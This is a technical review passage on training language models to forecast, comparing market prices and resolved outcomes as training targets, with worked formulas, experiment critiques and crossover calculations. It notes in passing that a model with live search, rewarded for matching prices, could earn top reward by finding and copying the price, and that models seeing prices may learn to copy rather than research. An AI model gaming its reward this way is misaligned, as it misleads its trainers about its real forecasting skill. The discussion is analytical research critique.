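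Averaging forecasts can also introduce a bias, as Witkowski and colleagues show with a loaded coin. The coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and heads and tails are equally likely to be the favored side. Two people each see a different flip, both see heads, and both correctly give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. Someone who had seen both flips would say 76%, so the average of the two forecasts is too close to 50%. A market price that only averaged traders' beliefs, as in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, would have the same bias unless traders also learned from the price.

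To compensate, Witkowski and colleagues move the average forecast away from one half, for example from 0.62 to 0.73. They tested this proxy on data from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to US intelligence agencies. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who shared at least 60 questions and used the outcomes of 30 questions to decide which member of each pair was better. They then tried to identify the same forecaster as better using a separate set of up to 30 questions, scored against either outcomes or the proxy.

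The proxy did slightly better than outcomes with four questions or fewer, but worse with five or more. With 30 questions, the proxy identified the better forecaster in an estimated 73% of cases, compared with 82% for outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the proxy had some bias. The result weakens the case for using market prices in training runs with thousands of questions, although a price in a busy market may be less biased than an adjusted average of volunteers' forecasts.

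Evidence on how people respond to proxy scores is mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes an experiment by Atanasov and colleagues in which proxy scoring improved accuracy on unlikely events as much as the Brier score did. In another experiment, people predicted the box-office revenue of Australian films and earned more for being close to the group's median answer. They did better than random guessing but were much more accurate on other questions that were scored against the true figures. The questions differed between the two conditions, and participants may not have fully understood the median rule.

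*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) proposes a correction for biased proxies. A researcher who knows how often a noisy yes-or-no signal is wrong in each direction can adjust the score so that, on average, it ranks forecasts as the real outcome would. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build such a signal, and estimate its error rates, from the forecasts themselves. The obvious way to measure bias in market prices is to compare past prices with what happened, so correcting a price target this way would require resolved outcomes.

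### Levy's simulation with arithmetic problems

Levy first compared the targets in a setting with known answers. The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, restricted to those with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, under three different rewards:

- The first reward depended on the squared distance from the correct answer, which stands for a known true probability.
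- The second treated the answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a weighted coin flip. A problem with the answer 62 had a target of 100 with probability 0.62 and a target of 0 otherwise, like the outcome of an event.
- The third rewarded only the correct format, so the model learned nothing about the answer.

Two early runs with coin flips gave opposite impressions. One ended close to the model trained on true answers and the other close to the model trained only on format. Levy therefore repeated the coin-flip training with different random draws and measured how often the model gave the original answer after 512 examples:

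| Reward | Share of exact answers |
|---|---|
| True number | about 0.75 |
| Coin flip | about 0.65 (standard deviation 0.025) |
| Format only | about 0.675 |

Levy concludes that noisy feedback is usually "actively harmful" and that true probabilities make training orders of magnitude faster. The first claim rests on a gap of one standard deviation between coin flips and format alone, and the format figure comes from a single run. The evidence that coin flips do worse than true probabilities is much stronger, with a gap of four standard deviations. The claim about speed goes beyond these figures, which compare the rewards after the same number of examples and don't show how many coin flips it would take to reach 0.75.

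The measure also heavily penalizes small errors on questions with near-even odds. It counts an answer of 60 or 64 as wrong when the true number is 62, although an error of that size would worsen a forecast's expected Brier score by only 0.0004.

Levy also left in place GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which further handicaps the model trained on outcomes. By the formula in the previous section, if the true probability is 0.75 and the model's answers cluster around 0.75, the division pushes them toward 0.90. This doesn't happen to the model trained on true probabilities. Some of the damage that Levy attributes to noise may therefore come from the training method, and in a note added in October 2026 Levy accepts that this weakens the outcome-based results.

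Even a clean version of the simulation would test an ideal price, because the first reward used the exact true probability, which no market provides. That reward's advantage over coin flips is therefore the largest that training on market prices could achieve.

### Levy's experiment with Polymarket prices

For the main experiment, Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket and used their current prices as targets. A search model from the company Perplexity wrote a short news summary for each question. Three sizes of Qwen 2.5 then went through the questions once. The reward was the log score with the price in place of the outcome, also called negative cross-entropy:

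m log q + (1 − m) log(1 − q)

Higher is better. Levy ran each size twice and compared the results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from Anthropic that received the same summaries but no extra training:

| Forecaster | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | not trained |

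Training took two to three hours on a single high-end graphics processor. Afterward, all three small models' forecasts were closer to market prices on average than Claude's, though the 7B model's advantage is uncertain because its result has a standard deviation of 0.275.

These scores are hard to judge because Levy reports no simple baseline. Answering 0.5 to every question scores −0.69, whatever the prices are. The small models scored worse than that before training, and Claude scored only slightly better. A different constant might have done much better. Because the score is linear in the price m, the best constant forecast is the average price, and its score depends only on that average. Always answering the average would score −0.42 if the average were 0.15, and −0.33 if it were 0.10.

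These scores are close to those of the trained models. Levy does not give the average price, but a low one is plausible. Polymarket splits a question such as who will win a party's nomination into a yes-or-no market for each candidate, and nearly all of these must resolve no. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from the models learning that popular Polymarket questions usually have low prices.

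The three model sizes also performed about equally well. Levy attributes this to the limited information in the summaries, but models that had mostly learned the typical price would show the same pattern. With longer summaries, the trained models improved somewhat and Claude improved much more, so the small models' advantage may hold only for short summaries.

A misleading summary could still mislead the models after training, so they were not just repeating a constant. One question was whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by 11 July 2025. The summary wrongly stated that it had been, and the model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.006. The search model wrote the summary on 6 October, almost three months after the deadline, so some readers suspected that later information had leaked into the experiment.

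Levy replies in the 2026 note that the model and the market had access to the same information, because the price also dated from October. This answers the charge of leakage, but a question about a deadline that passed months ago tests whether a model can read a news summary correctly rather than whether it can forecast.

Some summaries did contain the answer in another form. Levy checked all 1,024 summaries, short and long, and found one with the exact market price and seven with figures close to it. Four of the eight were short summaries used for the main results. Because the reward never falls below −5, Levy calculates that four questions out of 512 could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039. But the comparison used only 128 validation questions, and if they included all four, the limit would be about 0.16. That is still less than the average gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between the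 trained models and Claude, which had read the same summaries. The leak matters more for future experiments with live search, because a model rewarded for matching the price gets the highest reward by finding and copying it.

The model went through the 512 questions once, and the last 128 were the validation questions. It had not trained on them when it made its forecasts, but it might have trained on closely related markets, such as one about another candidate in the same race. Levy regrets not separating the training and validation questions in time, but says this has made no difference in later work.

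The most serious limitation is that Levy measured success by closeness to market prices. Claude loses points for disagreeing with traders even when the traders are wrong, while the small models were trained to match prices. The results show that a small model can cheaply learn to imitate prices on questions like these. The thesis doesn't report scores against resolved outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the model also becomes better at predicting events. Levy could have tested this once the markets resolved.

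### Levy's experiment with outcomes

Before turning to prices, Levy trained models on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models ended up answering 50% to every question, which gave them a Brier score of 0.25. Levy thinks outcomes are probably too noisy for efficient training at this scale, and suggests that the same noise held back the models that Turtel and colleagues trained on outcomes.

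The two experiments differed in much more than the target:

| | Price experiment | Outcome experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 512 high-volume Polymarket markets | Resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus |
| Evidence | A news summary written in advance | Up to five look-ups in old versions of Wikipedia articles |
| Measure of success | Closeness to the price | Brier score against the outcome |

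Any of these differences could have contributed to the failure. A small model has to choose a useful Wikipedia article, request the right part of it and extract something relevant, whereas the price experiment provided ready-made summaries. Levy also mentions that Wikipedia's servers could be unavailable or limit requests during training.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the models always answered 50%. About 29% of Metaculus questions resolve yes, and always answering 0.29 on a set with that rate would score 0.21. A few hundred outcomes are enough to estimate such a rate to within a few percentage points. If Levy's questions were similarly unbalanced, the models failed to learn even a pattern that was detectable despite the noise.

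Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't readily explain the result either, since it pushes forecasts away from 50%. But another weakness of GRPO could have kept the models at 50%. GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and when all 16 answers are 50%, they earn the same reward. A model that reaches this point for any reason, such as moving away from bad overconfident forecasts, then gets no learning signal from the reward. The same would happen with a price as the target.

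Other experiments have since succeeded with few outcomes. Ye and colleagues improved a model's Brier score by training on the outcomes of 1,028 Polymarket events, without the division. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used a Brier reward and just over 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that searched the web for evidence. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced its average number of searches per forecast from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, almost the same as the 0.256 scored by Anthropic's much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5.

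Both groups used larger models than Levy, whose largest had 14 billion parameters, and a larger model may need fewer outcomes. But the model that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2025 also had 14 billion parameters, and it improved after training on at least 10,000 outcomes. Levy's failed experiment is therefore weak evidence against outcome training in general.

### Experiments that change only the target

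Nobody seems to have published a direct test of Levy's conclusion, though a few studies come close. A direct test would train two copies of the same language model by reinforcement learning on the same questions and evidence, one with market prices as the target and the other with outcomes, and then score both on later outcomes.

The cleanest comparison is from football. Wunderlich and Memmert (2018), in *The Betting Odds Rating System*, used Elo ratings, a system from chess that gives each team a number and updates it after every match:

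new rating = old rating + k × (result − expected result)

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and k sets the size of the step. In a second version, Wunderlich and Memmert replaced the result with the expected result implied by bookmakers' pre-match odds, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. They applied both versions to nearly 15,000 matches over ten seasons and tested the forecasts on the last five.

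The ratings based on odds predicted results better. Their average loss, a form of the log score for which lower is better, was 1.391, compared with 1.403 for ratings based on results. The odds for the test matches themselves had a loss of 1.380, so learning from earlier odds closed about half the gap between the ordinary ratings and the betting market. The best step size was 175 for odds and 14 for results. According to Wunderlich and Memmert, this is because odds are closer to the expected result, and large steps based on actual results would make the ratings reflect luck.

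They illustrate this with Borussia Dortmund, a leading German club that fell to last place in February 2015. Its results-based rating dropped by almost 100 points, while its odds-based rating hardly moved. Dortmund recovered that season and finished second and third in the next two.

This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a price than from an outcome when the market is accurate. Football is a favorable case, though, because the same teams play every week and the odds were usually an average from 20 or more bookmakers. Both versions also used outcomes, since Wunderlich and Memmert converted rating differences into probabilities using three seasons of results. That step could correct some systematic errors in the odds, and a model trained only on prices would lack it.

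In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared training language models on outcomes alone with training them on outcomes plus crowd forecasts. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to adjust a larger model's forecasts, using 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, and tested it against the outcomes of later questions. Adding crowd forecasts made the model consistently better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. The results varied little across a broad range of relative weights for outcomes and crowd forecasts.

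This suggests that crowd forecasts contain information that single outcomes lack, but not that they could replace outcomes. Dai and colleagues used ordinary supervised training and changed only the final probability, not the larger model's reasoning. Their crowd target for Polymarket questions also included prices from the whole life of the market. Shortly before a market closes, its price is often near 0 or 1, so this target, unlike a price from the day of the forecast, already contains part of the outcome.

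Removing crowd forecasts from the training of *AutoCast++* (2023), an earlier forecasting system, left its accuracy on true-or-false questions at 66.7% and lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions only from 43.8% to 43.5%. The crowd forecasts helped a simpler version of the system more.

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, found a larger effect when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict whether announced mergers would go through. Their training target combined the outcome with a probability inferred from share prices. Removing the price from the target worsened the Brier score on 404 later deals from 0.151 to 0.181, with failed and successful deals weighted equally. The price made up at most 30% of the target, and its share fell to zero as a deal neared resolution.

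## The case for using prices and outcomes together

In a July 2025 position paper, Lee and colleagues argued that prices should supplement outcomes. In their view, a model trained only on prices will struggle to surpass the market, while a model trained only on outcomes can drift toward forecasts of 0% or 100%. They support this argument with a simulation rather than training runs.

Their example is a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft into orbit and return it by June 2024. They count the 14 March flight as a success, so y = 1. But a model that learns to answer 100% from the news available in December is probably no longer basing its forecasts on the evidence. For a single question of this kind, the December price is a better guide to the true probability than the outcome. Over many similar questions, outcomes become the better guide, because the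 luck in them averages out while the crowd's shared errors remain in the prices.

Lee and colleagues describe several ways to combine market prices with resolved outcomes. All of them require a market, so the model would train on outcomes alone for questions without one.

### Keeping answers that beat the crowd

The oldest method comes from Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. For each training question and forecast date, their system wrote 16 forecasts with reasoning, using two sets of news articles, four prompts and two models. They then built the training examples in three steps:

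1. Keep a forecast only if its Brier score is lower than the crowd's.
2. Discard it if it is more than 0.15 away from the crowd's forecast.
3. Replace its number with the average of that number and the crowd's forecast.

Suppose the crowd's forecast is 0.60 and the event happens. The rule keeps forecasts above 0.60 and up to 0.75, then averages each with the crowd's, so a forecast of 0.70 becomes a training target of 0.65. If the event doesn't happen, the rule keeps forecasts between 0.45 and 0.60 and averages them the same way. The target is therefore never more than 0.075 from the crowd's forecast. Lee and colleagues describe the rule as treating any forecast between 0.60 and 0.75 as correct when the event happens, which leaves out the averaging.

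Halawi and colleagues added the last two steps because they worried that selecting winners would make the model overconfident. In the earlier example, the true probability is 0.8. If the crowd's forecast is also 0.8 and the model gives 0.9 and 0.7, the rule keeps 0.9 when the event happens and 0.7 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.86. Averaging each forecast with the crowd's gives 0.85 and 0.75, which lowers the mean to 0.83 and halves the overshoot. In practice, the finished system erred mostly toward underconfidence, which Halawi and colleagues suspect came from safety training that teaches models to hedge.

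Only 13,253 of 73,632 forecasts passed the filter, and the budget allowed fine-tuning GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000. The complete system averaged three forecasts from this model with three from a model that wasn't fine-tuned, after dropping outliers. Its Brier score on 914 test questions was 0.179, compared with 0.186 for a version without the fine-tuned model and 0.149 for the crowd. Fine-tuning seems to have helped a little. But without a comparison to a model fine-tuned on outcomes alone or crowd forecasts alone, we can't tell whether the improvement came from combining them.

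None of the reinforcement learning experiments described so far uses this rule. Their rewards let a model learn from its bad answers as well as its good ones, whereas the filter discarded 82% of what the system wrote. Dai et al. and Jajal et al. did combine prices and outcomes, but in the training target.

### A penalty for distance from the price

Lee and colleagues also suggest keeping the outcome reward and adding a penalty for straying from the price. With squared distances, the model would minimize

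(q − y)² + λ(q − m)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over possible outcomes, this becomes

(q − p)² + p(1 − p) + λ(q − m)².

The slope with respect to q is 2(q − p) + 2λ(q − m). Setting it to zero gives the best forecast:

q* = (p + λm)/(1 + λ) = p + [λ/(1 + λ)](m − p)

A share λ/(1 + λ) of the price's error therefore remains in the forecast, however long the model trains. But the penalty also makes the training target less noisy. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on q, the penalized loss equals (1 + λ) times the squared distance between q and a blended target, (y + λm)/(1 + λ). For a given price, the standard deviation of this target is smaller than the outcome's by a factor of 1 + λ.

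Take an event with a true probability of 0.30 that the market prices at 0.36:

| Penalty λ | Share of the price's error that survives | Best forecast | Standard deviation of the blended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 0% | 0.300 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.312 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.330 | 0.23 |
| Price only | 100% | 0.360 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the remaining error of 0.03 adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score. The same error would matter more for an event with a true probability of 0.01, because the forecast would be 0.04, four times the true probability.

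The penalty in its blended form can also be compared with experiments that mixed the targets directly. The 30% ceiling on the price's share in Jajal and colleagues' merger experiment corresponds to a λ of about 0.43.

Lee and colleagues propose a different measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If the outcome reward is the log score and the divergence is taken from the price to the forecast, the best forecast is again (p + λm)/(1 + λ). Reversing the direction changes the formula slightly, but the best forecast in the example at λ = 1 is still about 0.33.

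The penalty should shrink as resolved questions accumulate. Suppose a model learns a single probability from n resolved questions that it can't tell apart, all with the same p and m. The expected squared error of what it learns is roughly

[λ/(1 + λ)]²(m − p)² + p(1 − p)/[(1 + λ)²n].

The first term is the surviving price error, which no number of questions reduces. The second is the noise from outcomes, which falls as n grows. The total is smallest at

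λ = p(1 − p)/[n(m − p)²]

so twice as many questions call for half the penalty. A large error in the price also calls for a smaller one.

The choice of λ should depend on the number of similar questions rather than the size of the whole training set. Polymarket lists many contracts on the price of bitcoin, but a US presidential election comes only once every four years, so a sensible λ would be lower for bitcoin than for elections. Researchers can't observe m − p, so they would have to choose λ by checking forecasts against later outcomes. The choice may not need to be precise, since Dai and colleagues got similar results over a broad range of weights.

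The penalty does not fix the flaw in standard GRPO, which is that dividing by the standard deviation pulls tightly clustered forecasts toward the median target instead of the mean. At λ = 1 and a price of 0.36, the blended target is 0.68 if the event happens and 0.18 if it doesn't. With a true probability of 0.30, the median target is 0.18 and the mean is 0.33, so the model would drift to 0.18. That is better than drifting to 0, as it would without the penalty, but researchers who add the penalty should still leave out the division.

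### Giving busy markets more weight

A price set by a few traders deserves less trust than one set by thousands. Lee and colleagues suggest lowering the penalty's weight, λ, for markets with few participants, but they don't give a formula. One simple option is to multiply λ by T/(T + 100), where T is the number of traders. If λ starts at 1, a market with 25 traders would get a weight of 0.2, and 17% of its price error would carry over to the model's forecast. With 900 traders, the weight would be 0.9 and 47% of the error would carry over.

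Halawi and colleagues used an all-or-nothing version, dropping Manifold and Polymarket questions with few forecasts or little trading. A sliding weight keeps more data, because a question with little activity can still contribute its outcome. Lee and colleagues think strict filtering makes sense when training relies heavily on crowd forecasts, but they point out that Turtel's group improved its models by training on outcomes without such filtering.

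Even researchers who train only on outcomes can use market data to choose their questions. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with at least $5,000 in trading volume and a price between 0.10 and 0.90 on the forecast date. The price range excluded questions that the crowd considered nearly settled.

The number of traders mainly indicates how noisy a price is. It is less informative about errors that many traders share, and weighting prices by it would give those errors the most influence in the busiest markets. Trading volume has the same limitation.

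### Showing the model the price

The model can also take the price as an input, along with the news. Lee and colleagues suggest including information about the market's reliability too. The reward still depends only on the outcome, so the best forecast is the true probability given all the evidence, including the price. If events like the one in the example happen 30% of the time when the market price is 0.36, the model can learn to answer 0.30. With the penalty at λ = 1, it would instead learn to answer 0.33.

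In principle, this lets the model correct the price's errors, but it needs many outcomes to learn how. It also needs a price whenever it makes a forecast. With a penalty, the model needs the price only in training, so it can later forecast events that no market covers.

Language models not trained in forecasting often use the price badly. In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) studied 856 Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call, where executives discuss quarterly results. The contracts covered 70 calls by 50 companies between April and December 2025. Seven days before each call, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without fine-tuning it, the transcript of the previous quarter's call and up to 100 news items.

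GPT-5.1 got a Brier score of 0.264 without the news or the transcript. The score fell to 0.237 with the news, 0.204 with the transcript and 0.199 with both. Adding the market price to the prompt as well lowered it to 0.167. The price alone scored 0.140, so the model would have scored better by repeating the price.

Kim and colleagues then tried what they call market-conditioned prompting. They told the model to treat the price as its starting estimate and revise it in light of the text. This improved the score to 0.147, still slightly worse than the price. Finally, they mixed the price with the revised forecast r:

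final forecast = 0.7m + 0.3r

In their example, the market price is 45% and the model revises this to 80%. The final forecast gives the market price a weight of 0.7 and the model's estimate a weight of 0.3, which produces 55.5%. They chose the 0.7 weight using separate data, where weights from about 0.6 to 0.8 worked similarly well.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.1402 | 0.0651 |
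| Price revised by GPT-5.1 | 0.1470 | 0.0514 |
| Mixture | 0.1392 | 0.0666 |

The mixture had the best Brier score, but it beat the market by only 0.001. The standard error of that difference would be about as large even if the 856 contracts were independent, and contracts on the same call are probably related. (The paper's text also gives the market's score as 0.1441, which would make the difference larger, but two of its tables give 0.1402.) The mixture was also slightly less well calibrated than the market.

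A mixture can beat both of its ingredients because their errors partly cancel. If two forecasts have Brier scores A and B, and their average squared distance from each other is D, a mixture with weight α on the first scores

αA + (1 − α)B − α(1 − α)D.

If the model copied the price exactly, D would be zero and mixing would gain nothing. The scores in the table imply a D of about 0.014, so the revised forecasts typically differed from the price by about 12 percentage points.

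The revisions were most useful when the market was unsure. The market had the better Brier score on 42 of the 70 contracts where it and the model fell on opposite sides of 50%. But the model did better on 22 of the 38 priced between 50% and 70%, compared with only 1 of the 14 priced above 70%.

Halawi and colleagues had found a similar pattern. On questions where the crowd's forecast was between 0.3 and 0.7, a simple average of their system and the crowd scored 0.233, compared with 0.240 for the crowd alone. On all questions, a mixture with 80% of the weight on the crowd improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146. Without the news articles and the fine-tuned model, the same kind of mixture scored 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone, so mixing helped only when the system contributed something the crowd's forecast lacked.

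Mixing in the market price after training resembles using the penalty during training, since a weight of 0.7 on the price passes on 70% of its error, as λ = 2.33 would. But a researcher who later finds that the market was biased can change the weight in seconds, whereas removing the bias from a trained model requires retraining it. The bias may also have affected the trained model's forecasts on questions that no market covers.

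### The copying objection

If a model can see the price during training, it may learn to copy it. In the example, copying the price of 0.36 instead of giving the perfect answer of 0.30 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0036. A model could get almost the full reward without reading any news, so training would do little to teach it how to research a question.

Afifi and colleagues base this objection on their own tests. When models could see the market price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215 on a variant of the Brier score, and none reliably beat the crowd's 0.189. Without the price, scores worsened by 0.055 to 0.075 for the large commercial models and by about 0.04 for the two smaller Qwen models, one trained and one untrained. These differences were several times larger than any training effect in the tests. Afifi and colleagues conclude that comparing models that can see the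 price measures how well they copy it.

The scores don't show that every model copied the market price, though. Exact copying would have scored 0.189, and the weakest model did much worse than that. In a recorded forecast about a possible diplomatic meeting between Donald Trump and Iran, the trained model could have looked up the price but did not. It answered 0.20, and the meeting didn't take place.

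*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) partly answers the objection. Murphy's system uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which starts from the crowd's forecast, searches for evidence and keeps a running summary of what it has found. Murphy measured accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score), so higher is better. On 200 market questions, the system scored 2.3 points above the crowd's 81.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system beat the crowd by 5.1 points in one of the two batches of questions and trailed it by 0.1 in the other.

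The system did significantly beat a simple baseline on a wider set of 400 questions. The baseline used crowd forecasts for the 200 market questions and historical base rates for the 200 questions about data series such as share prices. The gain was statistically clear only on the data questions, which had no crowd forecast to copy.

Murphy's results suggest that a model can also err by straying from the crowd forecast, not only by copying it. Without the running summary, the same model scored 78.9 on the market questions, below the score of the crowd forecast it had been given. Like GPT-5.1 in the earnings-call study, it moved away from a good estimate without enough reason.

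Neither Murphy nor Kim and colleagues trained the language model itself, so their results provide little evidence of what a model would learn from seeing prices throughout training. Afifi and colleagues did train a version with the price visible, and its calibration error fell from 0.099 to 0.065. However, the model may have improved only by copying a well-calibrated price more closely.

Afifi and colleagues avoided the problem in their main model by hiding the price and scoring its forecasts against outcomes, so the model could earn a reward only through research and prior knowledge. A researcher can still combine the forecast with the price afterward. The penalty also works with a hidden price, because the model then has to predict the price from the evidence. But if the model can see the price, the penalty strengthens the incentive to copy it, since an exact copy reduces the penalty to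 zero.

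## How many resolved questions it takes to outweigh a biased price

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. With enough resolved questions, the luck in the outcomes averages out and they become the better target. We can calculate how many questions that takes in a simple case.

### The crossover

Suppose, as in the calculation of the best penalty, that the model can't tell apart N questions with the same true probability p. The best it can learn from them is the average of its targets. If the outcomes are independent, their average has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N.

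Each market price can be written as m = p + b + e. Here b is a bias shared by all N prices, and e is independent noise that averages zero and has standard deviation s. Averaging the prices shrinks the noise but leaves the bias, so the expected squared error is b² + s²/N. The two targets are equally good when

p(1 − p)/N = b² + s²/N,

which gives

N* = (p(1 − p) − s²)/b².

With fewer than N* questions, prices are the better target. With more, outcomes are.

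Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and traders always price the event at 0.33, so b = 0.03 and s = 0. Then N* = 0.21/0.0009, or about 233. With that many questions, the share that resolve yes has a standard error of 0.03, the same size as the bias.

Because the bias enters as a square, halving it to 0.015 quadruples the crossover to 933 questions. The crossover also depends on p:

| Bias b | p = 0.05 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.50 |
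|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 475 | 2,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.015 | 211 | 933 | 1,111 |
| 0.03 | 53 | 233 | 278 |
| 0.06 | 13 | 58 | 69 |

Noise in individual prices matters much less than bias. If the prices in the example also scattered with a standard deviation of 0.10, the crossover would fall only from 233 questions to 222. Without bias, there is no crossover, and prices give the more accurate estimate as long as they vary less than outcomes. Levy's arithmetic simulation had no bias, so more coin flips could have narrowed the gap but not reversed it.

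Switching from prices to outcomes too early can add more error than switching too late. With 25 resolved questions in the example, the average outcome has a squared error of 0.0084, compared with 0.0009 for the price, so switching raises the expected Brier score by 0.0075. With 1,000 questions, the average outcome's error falls to 0.0002, but still using the price raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0007.

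In practice, researchers don't know b and must estimate it from the average gap between prices and outcomes. After 233 questions, this estimate has a standard error of 0.03, which is as large as the bias. The bias reaches two standard errors after about 933 questions. Outcomes will therefore usually become the better target long before researchers can show that prices are biased.

Shifting gradually from prices to outcomes avoids having to choose a moment to switch. When s = 0, the previous section's formula for the best penalty becomes λ = N*/N, which gives the price a share of N*/(N* + N) in the target. At the crossover, where N = N*, the shares are equal and the mixture has half the squared error of either target alone. The 30% share that Jajal and colleagues initially gave to the price would be ideal with 2.3 times as many comparable deals as at the crossover, or about 544 in the example.

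### When a price is an unbiased target

Whether a price is biased depends partly on what the model knows. Let X be the information the model has and Z the information traders have. The true probability p is then E[y | X], the average outcome over all cases that look the same to the model. Now suppose that Z includes everything in X, and that traders price the event correctly, so m = E[y | Z]. By the law of total expectation,

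E[m | X] = E[E[y | Z] | X] = E[y | X] = p.

The average price is therefore equal to p, and b is zero. The law of total variance splits the uncertainty in the outcome into two parts:

Var(y | X) = E[Var(y | Z) | X] + Var(E[y | Z] | X)

p(1 − p) = E[m(1 − m) | X] + Var(m | X).

Since m(1 − m) can't be negative, the price's variance is at most the outcome's variance, p(1 − p). The two variances are equal only if the price is always 0 or 1, which would mean traders already know the result.

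Suppose a model has read the national polls and correctly gives a candidate a 30% chance. Traders have also read the local press, which raises the chance to 50% in half of such races and lowers it to 10% in the other half. Every price is 20 points from the model's 30%, but the prices average 30%. Their variance is 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the outcomes, so one price is about as informative as five outcomes.

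Now suppose the model's input includes local press coverage that the traders have not read. The traders price every race at 0.30, which is still perfectly calibrated. Given the model's information, however, the true probability is either 0.50 or 0.10, so the price is always off by 0.20. Outcomes become a better target than prices once seven questions have resolved where the true probability is 0.50, or three where it is 0.10.

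The proof's middle step fails here because averaging E[y | Z] over cases with the same X gives E[y | X] only if Z contains X.

The condition doesn't have to hold exactly. Suppose traders notice a favorable local report 90% of the time and otherwise leave the price at 0.30. The average price after a favorable report is then 0.48 instead of 0.50, and it takes 616 outcomes to do better than the prices. If traders notice only half the reports, it takes 24 outcomes.

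A price can therefore be a good target for one model and a bad one for another. Levy's models read a short news summary, which probably contained little that traders in busy markets didn't know. A model that reads local news in twenty languages is more likely to find something traders missed. Even traders who have all the relevant information may weigh it badly, as the favorite-longshot bias suggests.

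### Prices as teachers

Machine learning researchers face the same trade-off in distillation, where a "student" model learns from the probabilities of a "teacher" model, usually a larger one, instead of from the correct labels. When a forecasting model trains on market prices, the prices serve as the teacher's probabilities.

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, begin with an ideal teacher that gives the true probabilities. They compare estimating a student's expected loss from those probabilities with estimating it from labels. Both estimates are right on average, but the one from true probabilities varies less between training samples. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) notes that this follows directly from the law of total variance, but that lower variance doesn't by itself explain why students become more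 accurate.

With outcomes as labels, the Brier loss of a correct forecast of 0.30 averages 0.21, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Computed from the true probability, the loss is 0.21 every time. A forecast of 0.50 is an exception, because its loss is 0.25 whatever happens. (Training still gets a noisy signal there, since the outcome determines whether the forecast should move up or down.)

Menon and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with known probabilities. They trained simple classifiers on 5 to 500 examples and repeated each comparison 100 times. Classifiers trained on true probabilities were noticeably more accurate than those trained on labels when examples were scarce, but the gap narrowed as the number of examples grew.

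For an imperfect teacher, they prove an upper limit on the expected squared error of the estimated loss:

(variance of the loss under the teacher)/N + C × (average distance between the teacher's and the true probabilities)²

where C is a constant. Only the variance term shrinks as N grows. In an earlier version, *Why distillation helps* (2020), they point out that with unlimited examples, the teacher's accuracy about probabilities is all that matters.

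The limit resembles b² + s²/N but is more pessimistic, because it assumes that none of the teacher's error averages out, including the random part. That assumption makes sense for a single neural network, whose accidental errors can recur across many examples, but traders' random errors on unrelated questions should largely cancel. Menon and colleagues caution that their limit may be loose, so a large value doesn't prove that a teacher will do harm.

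Random error in a teacher's answers is relatively easy to reduce. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that in linear regression, averaging k answers to the same input makes the noise fall in proportion to 1/k. A researcher could average several quotes for the same contract, which would reduce s but not b.

A teacher that picks the right answer more often can still produce a worse student. Menon and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing depth and used each to teach the same small network. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse. The 14-layer teacher produced the best student.

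In another test, they distorted the true probabilities without moving any of them across 0.5. One distortion turned 0.10 into 0.18 and 0.90 into 0.82, and others made the probabilities too extreme. The teachers all picked the right answer equally often, but the students trained on undistorted probabilities did best. By the same logic, a market could identify every favorite correctly and still be a poor target if it overpriced the longshots.

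Researchers can also accept some bias in exchange for lower variance without a market, by mixing each outcome with 0.5. This is called label smoothing. If 0.5 gets a weight of 10%, the target becomes 0.95 for yes and 0.05 for no. At a true probability of 0.30, this introduces a bias of 0.02 and lowers the variance from 0.21 to 0.17, which helps only with fewer than about 100 comparable questions. Using a market price involves a similar tradeoff, but the price reflects more information than 0.5.

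### A simulation with three dates

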